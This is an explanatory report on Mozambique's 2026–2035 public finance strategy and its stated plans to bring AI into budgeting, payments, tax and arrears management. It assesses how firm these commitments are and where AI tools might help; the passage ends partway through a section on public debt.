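# Mozambique's plan to use AI in public finance management, 2026–2035

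## How Mozambique's government budgets, pays and accounts for public money

In October 2026 the government of Mozambique approved a Public Finance Management Strategy for 2026–2035 (the Strategy). *Mozambique to Bring AI Into Public Finance Management Under 2026–2035 Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the government plans to introduce artificial intelligence into public finance management under the Strategy. A Public Finance Digital Transformation Plan (the Digital Plan) covers 2026 to 2030. It aims to make public financial processes more automated, transparent and integrated, according to Observador's *Governo moçambicano quer inteligência artificial a ajudar gestão das finanças do Estado* (2026).

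Public finance management is the set of rules, institutions and systems a state uses to plan, collect, spend, record and audit public money. For 2026 Mozambique's parliament approved spending of 520.6 billion meticais, against expected revenue of 407 billion meticais, or about 6.4 billion dollars, the news service allAfrica reported. At that exchange rate, roughly 63.6 meticais to the dollar, spending is about 8.2 billion dollars and the deficit of 113.7 billion meticais is about 1.8 billion dollars. The government expected foreign grants and loans to cover about 70 per cent of the deficit and domestic borrowing to cover the rest. The budget is large for the economy, at about 31 per cent of gross domestic product, which the government's budget proposal forecast at 1.665 trillion meticais, according to Club of Mozambique.

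The Mozambique Tax Authority (Autoridade Tributária de Moçambique) collects taxes and customs duties. The easiest way to see how the government spends this money is to follow a single purchase.

### One order of school desks

Suppose a district education office wants to buy 500 desks at 4,000 meticais each (both figures are invented). The order would cost two million meticais, or about 31,000 dollars.

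In April 2025 parliament approved the government's five-year priorities, set out in the *Programa Quinquenal do Governo 2025–2029* (Assembleia da República, 2025). Each year the government also draws up a Medium-Term Fiscal Scenario (CFMP), a rolling three-year projection of revenue, spending and debt. The 2025–2027 edition, *Cenário Fiscal do Médio Prazo* (Ministério da Economia e Finanças, 2024), describes the Scenario as the start of planning and budgeting. Its opening cabinet resolution requires the next budget to stay within the Scenario's overall limits unless the macroeconomic assumptions change. The government has since changed some of these assumptions. The cabinet approved the 2027–2029 edition in July 2026, and 360 Mozambique (2026) reported that the government had cut its growth forecast from 2.8 per cent to 0.59 per cent.

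Ministries, provinces and districts propose spending within the limits. The Ministry of Finance combines the proposals into the annual Economic and Social Plan and State Budget (PESOE), and parliament, the Assembly of the Republic, debates it and votes. The 2026 budget passed with 163 votes, all from the ruling Frelimo party, and all 55 opposition deputies present voted against. For the desks, this process produces one budget line that allocates an amount in meticais to this office for furniture this year.

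A budget line gives permission to spend, but the cash may come late or not at all. Orre (2025), in *Mozambique Governance and Public Finance Systems*, a study for the Norwegian aid agency Norad, reports that forecasts of domestic revenue have been generally realistic, while spending systematically falls short of the budget. The education office may have a budget line for two million meticais and still have to wait for the money from the treasury, the part of the Ministry of Finance that manages the state's cash.

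The next step is the commitment (*cabimento* in Portuguese). Before anyone delivers or pays for the desks, an official reserves two million meticais of the budget line for them in e-SISTAFE, the electronic system through which the government executes and records its budget. This lowers the balance that the office can use for other purchases. If an official orders desks without making this reservation, the system has no record of the order until the supplier asks for payment. This is one way the state builds up arrears, which are bills it has not paid by the due date.

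The tender and the contract come around the time of the commitment. Purchasing staff publish a notice, collect bids, compare them and sign with a supplier, and each step produces a document. Decree 22/2026 created a State Procurement Centre (Central de Aquisições do Estado). According to FAO's *Decreto n.º 22/2026* (2026), an entry in the UN food agency's database of laws, the centre must ensure integrity and transparency and promote the participation of small firms, women and young people. On 22 October 2026 Portal do Governo de Moçambique, the government's information service, announced central purchasing of goods and services, with an electronic platform on which suppliers can follow a tender from the notice to the result. Among other things, the government hopes that fewer companies will bid for work outside their usual line of business. Fael (2025) had already discussed an electronic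 procurement platform with World Bank finance in *Aquisições do Estado* in May 2025, and wrote that private firms and citizens had criticised state contracts for years as opaque and open to corruption.

Many contracts also need the approval (*visto prévio*) of the Administrative Court (Tribunal Administrativo) before they take effect. This approval leaves a decision on file. Lusa (2026), the Portuguese news agency, reported that the court examined more than 28,000 cases in the first half of 2026 and, by its own count, prevented 1.2 billion meticais of irregular spending, more than triple the figure for 2025. That sum is about 0.2 per cent of the year's budget. Some contracts are never sent to the court, and its count gives little information about them. In a brief on the state's 2024 accounts, the Centre for Public Integrity (CIP, 2025), a Mozambican watchdog, found public works that went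 ahead without the court's prior approval.

When the desks arrive, someone at the school or the district store counts them and signs a delivery note, and the supplier issues an invoice. Both documents may be on paper. Everything afterwards depends on that count, which e-SISTAFE cannot independently check. If 400 desks arrive but the note lists 500, the later records will match one another but repeat the error.

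At verification (*liquidação*), an official of the education office compares the contract, the delivery note and the invoice, and enters the amount the state owes in e-SISTAFE. A second official, who has a separate login and the authority to spend, then approves the payment order. The record shows the supplier, the amount, the bank account and the officials who acted. Because the two steps are separate, a false payment requires both officials to collude, or the second to approve the order without checking it.

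The treasury transfers the payment from the single treasury account, one central account for the state's money, directly to the supplier's bank account. This leaves a bank record that accountants can match with the payment order. Orre writes that the single account "in principle" allows the budget to be allocated properly and auditors to trace financial flows down to the lower units.

After the end of the year, the Ministry of Finance compiles the General State Account (Conta Geral do Estado), the government's report on what it collected and spent. Orre judges that the ministry publishes it each year in reasonable time. The Account does not list the desks separately because their cost is included in a total. An auditor with access to e-SISTAFE can trace that total back to the payment order, and from there to the paper file and the school.

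That auditor works for the Administrative Court. CIP's *Análise crítica do grau de implementação das recomendações do Tribunal* (2025) explains that, under Article 227 of the Constitution, the court checks whether the state collects and spends money lawfully and according to the rules. The court examines the General State Account and reports on it to parliament. In one recent case, according to allAfrica, it could confirm that $24.6 million had reached the State Budget but not what had happened to another $9 million. It told the government to reorganise the Account, substantiate the figures and present them again.

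When the court's public accounts chamber began working with the German development agency GIZ, it spent all its effort on approving contracts in advance and had carried out only a few audits, none of them of local governments, according to the INTOSAI Journal, a periodical for state audit bodies. By 2026 its work had shifted substantially. *Quando o problema não é falta de instituições* (2026), by the civil-society group CDD, notes that the Open Budget Survey, an international comparison, gave Mozambique only 50 points out of 100 for audit oversight in 2023 and urged the country to guarantee the court enough money. Parliament's scrutiny is also weaker at the end of the budget cycle than at the beginning. A 2021 assessment under the Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability method (PEFA), which scores countries' finance systems from A to D, rated its scrutiny of the budget above basic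 and its scrutiny of audit reports only basic.

### e-SISTAFE and the money outside it

SISTAFE, the State Financial Administration System, is a body of legal rules, and e-SISTAFE is the software that puts them into practice. Parliament passed the first SISTAFE law in 2002, and e-SISTAFE followed in 2004. The current law is Law 14/2020, which Orre considers an improvement on the earlier versions.

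Mozambique's public finances collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1990s and early 2000s the government rebuilt them around transparency and checks and balances, with designs and technical help from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the British aid ministry and others. Donors were then paying large sums directly into the state budget, and Orre describes this money as the incentive for the reforms. Before e-SISTAFE, spending offices commonly received advances and accounted for them afterwards on paper. With the new system, the treasury could pay suppliers directly and record each payment at the same time.

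CEDSIF, the Centre for the Development of Finance Information Systems (Centro de Desenvolvimento de Sistemas de Informação de Finanças), is a state body under the Ministry of Finance that develops, maintains and runs e-SISTAFE. Other officials decide what the education office buys and whether the treasury pays. CEDSIF would probably have to connect any AI tool to e-SISTAFE, while other officials would act on the tool's results.

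e-SISTAFE has to serve a dispersed state. Orre counts 11 provinces, 154 districts and 63 municipalities with elected governments, as well as state-owned enterprises, public agencies and institutes. The government is still extending e-SISTAFE to lower tiers and spending units, so coverage is uneven. Its core users are the ministries, provinces and districts that spend from the State Budget. Municipalities have their own budgets, so the state's accounts should record treasury transfers to them, and the municipalities' accounts should record what they buy. State-owned enterprises keep company accounts and can run up debts that the state later becomes responsible for, as happened at great cost in the hidden debts scandal of 2016. Some donor projects pay from separate bank accounts.

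The evidence on the quality of transaction records in e-SISTAFE is mixed. The 2021 PEFA assessment found no area of Mozambique's public finance management at the level of best practice. It gave one of its few above-basic scores to the controls on access to e-SISTAFE records, which protect the data from tampering. Payroll controls, internal audit and controls on non-salary spending scored only as basic. CIP reported in December 2025 that, two decades after e-SISTAFE was created, its modules still do not exchange data properly, and that this compromises the reliability of the public accounts. The findings on access controls and data exchange can both be right, because limiting who can open or alter a record does not ensure that the records in different modules agree.

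Neither finding shows whether the records are true. In September 2025 the minister for state administration acknowledged that the payroll included nearly 19,000 "ghost workers", nonexistent employees who were paid salaries. According to Orre, networks of senior and junior officials organise this fraud in collusion with banks and oversight institutions, and ghost workers tend to reappear after being removed. The records of a payment to a ghost worker can be complete, with an authorised official at each step, so software that looks only for missing steps would not detect the fraud.

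People who know the system disagree about its direction. Orre, writing in December 2025, rates public finance management in Mozambique as weak, the lowest grade on the study's scale. Like earlier researchers, Orre dates the decline from about 2010, when the prospect of large gas revenues made the government more willing to ignore donors' conditions. On this view, the fundamental problem is political, and neither technology nor technocrats can make up for a lack of will to reform. The IMF was more hopeful that same month. Its *Fortalecimento da Gestão das Finanças Públicas em Moçambique* (2025), a set of slides on a technical assistance project for the Ministry of Finance, says the project improved the ministry's control of the budget cycle and gave the public more fiscal information. It also describes the coming finance management strategy as an opportunity. These are the IMF's claims about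 its own project, so they deserve some caution. In the IMF's 2026 country report, its executive directors were still asking for better public financial management.

### Bodies that are new or about to change

The Ministry of Finance appears in documents up to 2024 as the Ministry of Economy and Finance. There is now a separate Ministry of Planning and Development. Carla Louveira was finance minister in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Sustainability of Public Finances and Vitality of Private Sector Crucial for Development* (2026).

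The Administrative Court may lose its role as external auditor. The INTOSAI Journal reports that there is agreement at the highest level of government on an independent Court of Auditors (Tribunal de Contas), and that a constitutional reform to create it is under way. Until then, the Administrative Court remains the external auditor, and it was still approving contracts in 2026.

In December 2025, parliament approved a General Inspectorate of the State, within the executive, to inspect the services that state institutions provide. It was the first of four new institutions, and the other three were still unfinished in March 2026, according to CDD's *When the problem isn't a lack of institutions* (2026). CDD doubts that a lack of institutions is the problem with oversight. The Digital Transformation and Innovation Agency (ATDI, the Digital agency) was also set up in March 2026. allAfrica reported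 that its job includes getting the state's digital platforms, data centres and procurement processes to work together. CEDSIF runs one of the most important of those platforms, so the two bodies will have to agree on who sets its technical standards.

### Three things that go by the name of AI

The government had planned to use AI in public finance before the Strategy. In July 2025, Lusa (2025) reported that the Medium-Term Fiscal Scenario for 2026–2028 included a plan to introduce AI tools to support the tax authorities, as one of the measures to raise revenue by 2028. People who plan or sell finance systems use the phrase "AI tools" for at least three quite different kinds of software.

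The simplest tool is a fixed rule, which a person writes and software applies to every transaction. For example, a rule can stop a payment if the same supplier has already been paid for an invoice with the same number. Anyone can read the rule, and an auditor can work out exactly why it stopped a payment. However, a supplier can easily get round it by adding a letter to the invoice number. Many specialists would not call this AI, though in an office that lacks such checks it may do more good than more complex software.

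A statistical model is built from past records. Suppose that CEDSIF had records of ten years of furniture purchases, each marked if auditors later found it irregular. A program could search them for the combinations of price, date, supplier and office that tended to go with irregularity, and then give the order for 500 desks a score between 0 and 1. If the score was above some threshold, the tool would flag the order for a person to check. Nobody has written down a reason for the score, so it is harder to explain to a supplier waiting for payment. The model is also based only on the irregularities that auditors caught. If they seldom visited remote districts, the records will show few irregularities there, and the model may well give purchases in those districts low scores.

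Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read and write text. One could read scans of the contract, the delivery note and the invoice, pick out the quantity and price in each, and draft a message telling the verifying official that the contract is for 500 desks but the delivery note lists 400. The other two kinds of software normally need such figures already arranged in columns. A language model can also misread a figure or supply one that is not on the page, and its message will be just as fluent when it does.

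Developers can also let a language model operate other software, and they usually call such a system an agent. An agent with a login to e-SISTAFE could fetch the three documents, complete the verification and prepare the payment order without anyone typing. But the spending cycle relies on different people holding different logins. If the ministry let one agent both prepare and approve a payment order, the order would get one check instead of the current two, however accurate the agent was.

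## What the strategy says about AI and how firmly it commits the government

The cabinet probably approved the Strategy at its 19th session, on Tuesday 7 July 2026, three months before it drew attention in October. That date rests on one press account, 360 Mozambique's *Mozambique Approves Medium-Term Fiscal Framework for 2027–29*, which relies on the newspaper Diário Económico. 360 Mozambique's *LNG Projects to Drive Mozambique Growth to 9.5% by 2029* confirms that the cabinet met that day and approved the Medium-Term Fiscal Scenario for 2027–2029. Observador ran a story by Lusa on 8 October, and Whitehead called the Strategy "newly approved" on 17 October.

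Cabinet documents in Mozambique often reach journalists some time after approval. The cabinet approved a national intellectual property strategy on 30 June 2026, and Lusa obtained it on 22 July. The three-month gap for this Strategy is longer, and the Ministry of Finance may have finished or released the text only in October.

The cabinet's communiqué of 7 July or an entry in the Boletim da República, the official gazette, would settle the matter. Neither was easy to find online in early December 2026, nor were the full texts of the Strategy and the Digital Plan, so the account of their contents below is based on short press summaries.

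Several other government plans have similar names or subjects. allAfrica's *Government Announces Plan to Pay Its 81.3 Billion Meticais Debt to Suppliers* (2026) describes a separate cabinet strategy for paying suppliers, which the finance minister announced in the week of the Lusa story. In September the government was still drawing up a plan to digitalise public services in general by 2029, according to Portal do Governo de Moçambique. A national AI strategy for 2027–2031 was still being prepared in December, allAfrica reported.

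### The published aims

The Strategy's aims, as published in July, were general. 360 Mozambique reported that the Strategy is meant to modernise the management of public resources and make the system more transparent, efficient and "results-oriented". The government also expects better use of public funds, a stronger fiscal balance and better services for citizens. This account does not list pillars or mention AI.

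The October summaries by Whitehead and Observador mention AI but do not name a tool, an office that would use it, a supplier, a deadline or a sum of money. The full Strategy may well be more specific. Using AI to flag irregular payments or to forecast the treasury's cash would fit the published aim, but these summaries do not show that the government has promised either.

The Digital Plan covers the first half of the Strategy's ten years. The Strategy probably sets goals for public finance as a whole, and the Digital Plan sets out the work on software and data up to 2030. Whitehead connects AI with the Strategy, while Observador mentions AI in the headline to a summary of the Digital Plan. Both would be right if AI is part of the digital work the ministry plans to use to carry out the Strategy. It is unclear whether the cabinet approved the Digital Plan together with the Strategy or the ministry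 adopted it separately.

### The IMF and Swiss project

When the IMF presented the results of its technical assistance in Maputo in December 2025, its slides already paired the coming finance management strategy with an information technology plan, the PDTI. One slide calls the PDTI a plan for digital transformation, so it was probably an early version of the Digital Plan, or at least the groundwork for it. The IMF had carried out a diagnosis to support the PDTI, and under that heading the slides list systems that exchange data more easily, the use of data in decisions, and stronger cyber security and maintenance.

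Switzerland's economic affairs ministry, SECO, is the IMF's partner in the project, which began in 2020 with a budget of $3.1 million. The project provided a resident adviser, a coordinator and several visits by short-term experts. The slides do not mention AI. They recommend that the finance management strategy focus on improving basic functions, including forecasting revenue, spending and debt. They also advise the government to choose and order its reforms according to what its staff and budget can manage. AI could still fit this advice if it helped with one of the basic functions.

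### The earlier plan for AI in tax

The government's most specific statement on AI in public finance predates the Strategy and concerns tax. The Medium-Term Fiscal Scenario for 2026–2028 includes a measure to strengthen the Tax Authority's analytical capacity "through the introduction of artificial intelligence", as quoted by Lusa in July 2025. The measure does not specify which taxes the AI would cover or what the authority would buy.

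The Scenario divides its measures into "priority" and "structural" ones and lists AI among the structural ones. The priorities include investment in digitisation, links between computer systems, a better tax register and closer control of large companies. The authority could make progress on these without buying an AI tool, and they would also supply much of the data that such a tool needs.

Other structural measures resemble uses of AI but don't mention it. The government wanted a "segmented and predictive" approach to tax control, with risk profiles of taxpayers, and real-time monitoring of high-value transactions. The tax authority could do some of this with fixed rules, such as one that alerts an inspector whenever a company with no declared income imports goods above a certain value.

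iAfrica, the site that also carried Whitehead's report, published a much longer list of uses for the same tax plan. Some of the items, such as predictive audits and real-time monitoring, look like elaborations of measures that Lusa quoted. Others have no counterpart in those quotations. They include chatbots to guide taxpayers, automated review of documents, and "digital twin" simulations, which are computer models for trying out a change in tax policy before making it. The article moves between Mozambique's plan and the general benefits of AI in tax administration without a clear line between them. The extra items should not count as government commitments unless they turn up in the Scenario itself.

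iAfrica also dates the Scenario's approval to June 2024, whereas Lusa gives 24 June 2025. Lusa is almost certainly right. Mozambique's Ministry of Finance published the 2025–2027 edition in 2024, with fiscal targets up to 2027, so an edition that runs to 2028 belongs to the following year. The July 2026 approval of the 2027–2029 edition fits the same yearly rhythm. In addition, Lusa (2025) quoted the document's forecast of the deficit for "this year", followed by projections for 2026, 2027 and 2028. The current year was therefore 2025. The official 2024 edition settles the year, but the exact day rests on Lusa alone.

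The wrong date may have spread from one tax website to others. VATupdate's *Mozambique's Tax Transformation Agenda Embraces AI to Boost Compliance and Revenue* (2025) also gives June 2024. The post credits another site, VATCalc, and carries a notice that AI wrote part of it.

The Scenario's baseline forecasts only a small rise in tax revenue, from 21.3 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 21.5 per cent in 2028, Lusa reported. Based on the Scenario's figures for 2028, the extra 0.2 points would be worth about 3.8 billion meticais, or roughly 60 million dollars at the 2026 exchange rate. All the tax measures and changes in the economy could contribute to that increase. There is no separate estimate for AI, so nobody will be able to judge from the revenue figures alone whether it worked.

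### A project proposal without confirmed money

In October 2025 the Ministry of Communications and Digital Transformation presented seven digital projects in Maputo for foreign partners to consider, with technical support from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). The meeting was part of the Italian Digital Flagship for Africa. One proposal was "Smart Public Finance", which UNDP's *Accelerating Mozambique's Digital Transformation Through Partnership and Innovation* (2025) describes in a single line about transparency, efficiency and accountability in financial management.

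Italy's development agency, the World Bank, the European Union and the German agency GIZ attended, among others. UNDP wrote of "bankable" projects, meaning ready for a funder to consider, but did not mention AI or report that anyone had agreed to fund this project. "Smart" could equally mean an AI tool or ordinary software that connects two databases. Another of the seven proposals, for a national data centre and a state-controlled cloud, could matter as much to AI in finance, because the ministry will have to decide where its tools run and where the records are kept.

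### How firm the statements are

In nearly all the published statements, the government says only that it wants AI. Stronger commitments would be setting a date for a particular piece of work, funding it, or buying and running a system.

| Statement | Source | Firmness |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce AI into public finance management | The Strategy, as reported by Whitehead | An aim, within a period that ends in 2035 |
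| Make financial processes more automated, transparent and integrated | The Digital Plan, as reported by Observador | An aim for 2026–2030, under a headline about AI |
| Introduce AI to strengthen the Tax Authority's analysis | The 2026–2028 Scenario, as quoted by Lusa | A listed measure for a three-year period, with no sum attached |
| Carry out "Smart Public Finance" | UNDP | A proposal to funders that does not name AI |

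The tax measure is the closest to a dated action, but 2028 is the end of the Scenario's period and may not be a deadline for the measure itself. None of the four statements gives a budget for an AI tool or describes a tool that the state has bought or is running.

At the same session in July, the cabinet made a much firmer commitment on fuel than on AI. According to 360 Mozambique, the cabinet authorised the payment of 50 million dollars to secure supplies of liquid fuel. The ministry would pay foreign suppliers from its account at the Bank of Mozambique, and the body that requested the fuel would provide the money in advance. The published aim for AI includes a purpose but no amount, account or party that must pay.

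### What legal force a cabinet strategy has

Mozambique's cabinet usually approves strategies by resolution. Lusa reported that it approved the intellectual property strategy, which also runs from 2026 to 2035, by Resolution 53/2026. It very probably approved the public finance strategy the same way, though only the gazette can confirm this.

Such a resolution states government policy and directs the ministries to follow it. The cabinet can change the policy without asking parliament. A law such as the current SISTAFE law is different because parliament passes it and officials act unlawfully if they ignore it. If the ministry has not introduced an AI tool by 2035, the Strategy would probably give taxpayers and suppliers no legal claim against it. The consequences would be political, and perhaps financial if a donor had tied money to the reform.

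The cabinet can also create bodies and set rules by decree. Decree 4/2026 created the Digital agency and repealed a 2017 decree. It took effect on the day it was published, according to *Decreto n.º 4/2026* (2026) in FAOLEX, FAO's database of laws. By contrast, approval of the Strategy did not by itself create a system or a post.

A cabinet resolution can still set detailed requirements. In November 2025 the government published its Economic Recovery and Growth Plan for 2025–2029. The resolution that approved it includes a table of actions, indicators and deadlines, according to *Resolution No. 43/2025 approving Economic Recovery and Growth Plan* (2025), in the collection of laws kept by UNEP, the UN environment agency. The resolution also sets up a monitoring council under the prime minister, which must report to the cabinet. If the Strategy has a similar table with a line for AI, the commitment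 is considerably firmer than the press summaries suggest.

### Where the money would have to come from

A strategy does not create a budget line, so it does not authorize any office to spend. The 2026 budget was already in force when the cabinet approved the Strategy, so any work on AI in 2026 would need money from existing budget lines, outside sources or a budget revision.

The government proposed such a revision in October, asking parliament for another 3.6 billion meticais (about $56.5 million) of public investment from unspent gas revenue. The priority was to repair flood-damaged infrastructure, allAfrica reported.

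The 2027 budget is therefore the first full budget that the ministry could prepare using the Strategy. The cabinet approved the Strategy and set the overall spending limits for 2027–2029 on the same day, and money for AI would have to fit within those limits. The government's five-year programme provides weaker support for the Strategy. The programme is based on the National Development Strategy for 2025–2044 and on sector strategies, according to the text in FAOLEX, but parliament approved it in April 2025, more than a year before the finance strategy was ready.

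Including a sum in a medium-term plan also doesn't guarantee that it will be in the budget. The 2026–2028 Scenario projected revenue of 417.4 billion meticais for 2026, but the projection in the budget that parliament later passed was 407 billion. The Scenario put the 2026 deficit at 3.2 per cent of GDP, Lusa reported, while the deficit in the budget is about 6.8 per cent. Foreign grants may be counted differently in the two deficit figures, but a gap this large is a reason for caution about any plan that depends on money two or three years ahead.

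The government can approve a strategy before it has the money to carry it out. AIM News' *Climate financing strategy approved* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the cabinet approved a climate finance strategy with a budget of 37.2 billion dollars. That is about 1.4 times the GDP that the government forecast for 2026. The cabinet spokesperson said that the country still needed to raise the resources at home and abroad. If the Strategy or the Digital Plan turns out to include a cost for AI, readers would still need to find out who has agreed to pay it.

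Money is likely to be tight in the first years. The IMF estimated in its 2026 country report that the deficit fell from 6.2 per cent of GDP in 2024 to 4.5 per cent in 2025, largely because the government spent less on goods, services and capital projects, the categories that normally cover software, computers and outside specialists. The IMF expected interest payments to widen the deficit again. The government is counting on gas to improve its finances. It forecasts growth of 9.5 per cent in 2029 as new gas projects start production, 360 Mozambique reported, but that would be late for the Digital Plan, which ends in 2030.

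Foreign support could fill part of the gap, and the IMF slides include an example of how long that can take. In 2013–2014 an IMF assessment recommended that Mozambique better manage its fiscal risks, which are possible costs to the state such as the debts of a state-owned enterprise that fails. The government then made fiscal risk management a pillar of its first national finance management strategy. Danish, Belgian, Irish and Swiss projects with the IMF followed, including a Belgian project of €1 million and an Irish one of €210,000. The ministry set up a small unit for fiscal risks and later a national directorate.

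The IMF, again judging its own work, calls this a success story, but the directorate does exist. It began as a few lines in an assessment and a strategy, and setting it up took years of outside money, resident advisers and changes to the law. AI in public finance is also mentioned in a strategy, but there is no public sign yet of a comparable programme to carry it out.

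## Which financial problems AI could help with

The published summaries of the Strategy do not name a use for AI, so the Ministry of Finance still has to choose one. The ministry's main problems are unpaid suppliers, a large wage bill, falling tax revenue, debt, and gaps in the accounts for gas revenue. An AI tool can help only where records it can read contain evidence of the problem, and it is worth buying only if nothing simpler would work as well.

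### Unpaid suppliers

In May 2026 the finance minister, Carla Louveira, told parliament that unpaid supplier bills had fallen from 31.2 billion meticais at the end of 2024 to 12.8 billion (about $200 million) at the end of 2025, Lusa reported. In October she said the debt to suppliers was 81.3 billion meticais (about $1.27 billion), according to allAfrica. That total included 38.9 billion of recorded unpaid expenditure and 33 billion of potential liabilities, which leaves 9.4 billion unexplained.

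The ministry's breakdown by year accounts for the rest. Verdade, an independent newspaper that is very critical of the government, published it in November 2026 in the article *Chapo mais do que duplica para meia centena de biliões de Meticais*.

| When the bills arose | Unpaid, billion meticais |
|---|---|
| 2007–2017 | 9.3 |
| 2018–2022 | 0.5 |
| 2023 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 6.2 |
| 2025 | 29.2 |
| Potential liabilities | 33 |

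The rows for 2018 to 2025 add up to 38.9 billion before rounding. The total for the bills from 2007 to 2017 is very close to the missing 9.4 billion.

The 12.8 billion that Louveira reported in May probably covered only the remaining unpaid bills from 2024 and earlier. In late 2025, she said the state had paid 17.2 billion of that older debt by the third quarter and still owed 13.2 billion, according to 360 Mozambique's *“2024 Debt to Suppliers Estimated at Over $200 Million,” Reveals Finance Minister*. If the May figure had also included newer bills, it would almost certainly have been higher, because the ministry now counts 29.2 billion from 2025 alone.

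Different definitions and newly found bills both help explain the gap. The October total adds a year of new bills, some very old ones, and unverified claims that companies reported to the ministry. 360 Mozambique's *Government Prepares New Strategy to Repay 81.3 Billion Meticais Owed to Suppliers* describes those claims as one of the two main parts of the debt. However, the ministry's breakdown gives 9.7 billion for 2018–2024, about 3 billion less than the May figure. Payments in early 2026 may account for the difference.

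It is also unclear how much of the 38.9 billion was in e-SISTAFE before 2026. allAfrica calls it recorded expenditure. But Louveira told parliament in May that the ministry would send a circular to collect information on debts that offices had run up without budget cover from 2018 to 2025. The 38.9 billion covers the same years, so part of it may come from the replies.

Suppose the district education office had ordered its 500 desks without a commitment, and the supplier's invoice was still in a drawer. A model trained only on the bills in e-SISTAFE would have no information about this order. Its estimate of what the state owed would have left out the 33 billion, about two-fifths of the October total, though some of that amount may turn out to be false or duplicate claims. It might also have left out many of the bills from 2025. Developers would not have noticed these omissions in their tests,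 because the test records would have had the same gap. The model would also have made offices that place orders outside the system look well run, because they have few late bills on record.

Suppliers do hold evidence of these orders in their invoices and signed delivery notes. Some may also have declared the sales to the Tax Authority for value added tax (VAT). The ministry runs a hotline with public prosecutors for reports of corruption, which could bring in more evidence.

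A lack of cash is one cause of the arrears. The IMF's *Republic of Mozambique* (2026), its regular assessment of the economy, estimates that the government ran a deficit of 4.5 per cent of GDP in 2025 and covered 1.9 percentage points of it by not paying what it owed, up from 0.3 points in 2024. The IMF also blames unrealistic budgets and weak spending controls. It recommends that the government require every purchase to go through commitment, verification and payment, in that order.

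This is a fixed rule, so the ministry does not need AI to apply it. The state could tell suppliers that an order without a commitment number is not valid, which would give them a reason to refuse such orders. The government's plan takes some steps in this direction. It will amend the decree on delegated powers so that no office can contract for spending outside its budget, and publish a manual with measures against officials who create new arrears.

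The existing claims are harder to settle. The government wants to check all old debts within 90 days, then pay small suppliers six billion meticais a year, with priority for health and defence. According to Verdade, the state will pay 27.5 billion in instalments until 2031 and convert another 20.7 billion, owed to 68 suppliers, into five-year treasury bonds. At six billion a year, the instalments would take about four and a half years, which fits the five years in The Rio Times' *Mozambique Owes Suppliers US$1.29 Billion* (2026). But Oeil d'Afrique's *Budget 2027 du Mozambique* (2026) reports 13.6 billion for 22,232 suppliers in 2027 alone, with securities for only seven others. The government may have changed the plan, or the two accounts may cover different groups of suppliers.

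Checking these claims is a good use for AI. The ministry counts 45,617 suppliers, so it would have to check more than 500 a day to finish in 90 days. Officials can examine the 68 largest by hand, whose claims make up 43 per cent of the 48.2 billion meticais. The rest average about 600,000 meticais ($9,500) per supplier, which is too little to justify a day of an inspector's time on each. A language model could extract the figures from the documents, and fixed rules could then find quantities that disagree or invoices claimed twice. The General Finance Inspectorate, which is responsible for validating the claims, would examine these cases. It would still need to visit some schools and clinics to check that the goods arrived.

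If the 90 days began in October, they end in January 2027, too soon for the ministry to buy and test an AI tool. But the payments will go on for years, and the 33 billion in potential liabilities will probably take longer than 90 days to settle.

### The wage bill

According to the IMF, the state's wage bill was 210 billion meticais (14.4 per cent of GDP) in 2024 and an estimated 13.9 per cent of GDP in 2025. Louveira said in October 2026 that wages and debt service together took 86 per cent of monthly revenue. A September headline on allAfrica put the share for 2027 at 96 per cent. The government plans to cut the wage bill to 12 per cent of GDP in 2027 and 10.7 per cent in 2029, according to RTP's *Moçambique prevê cortar massa salarial do Estado para 10,7% do PIB* (2026).

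Higher pay is the main cause of the high public wage bill. The IMF's figures imply that between 2016 and 2024 the average public wage more than doubled, while the number of employees grew by about a fifth. A new single salary scale pushed the wage bill to 16.1 per cent of GDP in 2022. Public employees make up 4.3 per cent of all workers in Mozambique, against an average of 8.3 per cent in the African countries the IMF chose for comparison.

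Ghost workers account for a small part of the cost. Lusa reports an official estimate of 370,000 state employees. If each of the nearly 19,000 ghost workers had received the average wage, they would have cost about 10.8 billion meticais in 2024, or 0.7 per cent of GDP. Removing all of them would achieve less than a quarter of the reduction the government wants by 2029.

Software can at least read the payroll. Fixed rules could find two salaries going to one bank account, or an employee listed as dead in the civil register. The government already plans more audits and "proof of life" checks, in which employees must show that they exist. A statistical model might later help detect collusion among several officials by finding unusual patterns across a whole office.

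The larger savings depend on political decisions. The government plans to limit hiring, speed up retirement and halve the rate of long-service bonuses. The IMF also wanted it to freeze promotions and not pay the extra "13th month" salary in 2026. The government replied that the IMF's overall package was not politically feasible, and in January it announced it would pay 40 per cent of the 13th month.

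### Tax collection

Tax revenue fell from 20.3 per cent of GDP in 2024 to 18.7 per cent in 2025. The IMF attributes the fall to the unrest after the October 2024 election, which closed businesses and reduced imports. By the end of the third quarter of 2025, the state had collected 68.4 per cent of the revenue it expected for the year, allAfrica reported. At an even pace, it would have collected 75 per cent by then.

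The IMF describes Mozambique's tax-to-GDP ratio as relatively high. It mainly wants the government to tax more things, by ending some VAT exemptions and zero rates and raising excise duties. The government would need to pass new laws to make these changes, but it would not need AI. The IMF estimates that they would bring in 0.8 per cent of GDP, or about 12.5 billion meticais based on 2025 GDP.

The government expects digital tax processes and taxes on digital transactions to raise about 1 per cent of GDP in 2026. IMF staff seem doubtful, since they forecast total revenue of 22.4 per cent of GDP in 2026, only slightly above the 22.2 per cent they estimate for 2025.

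Tax is nevertheless a promising area for AI because the authority receives so many declarations. It can also check import figures against trading partners' export figures. The IMF has found a widening gap between Mozambique's trade statistics and those of its partners, and suggests that companies short of foreign currency may be using informal channels. If South Africa recorded far more tyre exports to Mozambique than Mozambican customs recorded as imports, inspectors would know to look at tyres. Ordinary software can make this comparison, and a statistical model could then help choose which shipments to inspect. Some gaps will have innocent causes, such as goods in transit to Zimbabwe or Malawi.

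The state's own arrears make it harder to choose which taxpayers to inspect. The IMF warns that late payment by the state encourages companies not to pay tax, and Mozambique's business confederation, CTA, has asked the government to set its debts to companies against their tax bills. A model without data on arrears could flag a company that paid its taxes late because the state had not paid the company's invoice.

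### Debt and the treasury's cash

Government debt reached $17.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, allAfrica reported, and Jornal Económico's *Dívida pública de Moçambique passa 75% do PIB até junho* (2026) puts public debt at more than 75 per cent of GDP. The IMF's estimate for the end of 2025 was higher, at 91.4 per cent, probably mostly because it includes loans that the state hydrocarbons company, ENH, has from its partners in gas projects. These loans came to $4.1 billion at the end of 2024. Neither the government nor the IMF seems to count all the debt owed to suppliers, though the planned bonds will turn part of it into ordinary domestic debt.

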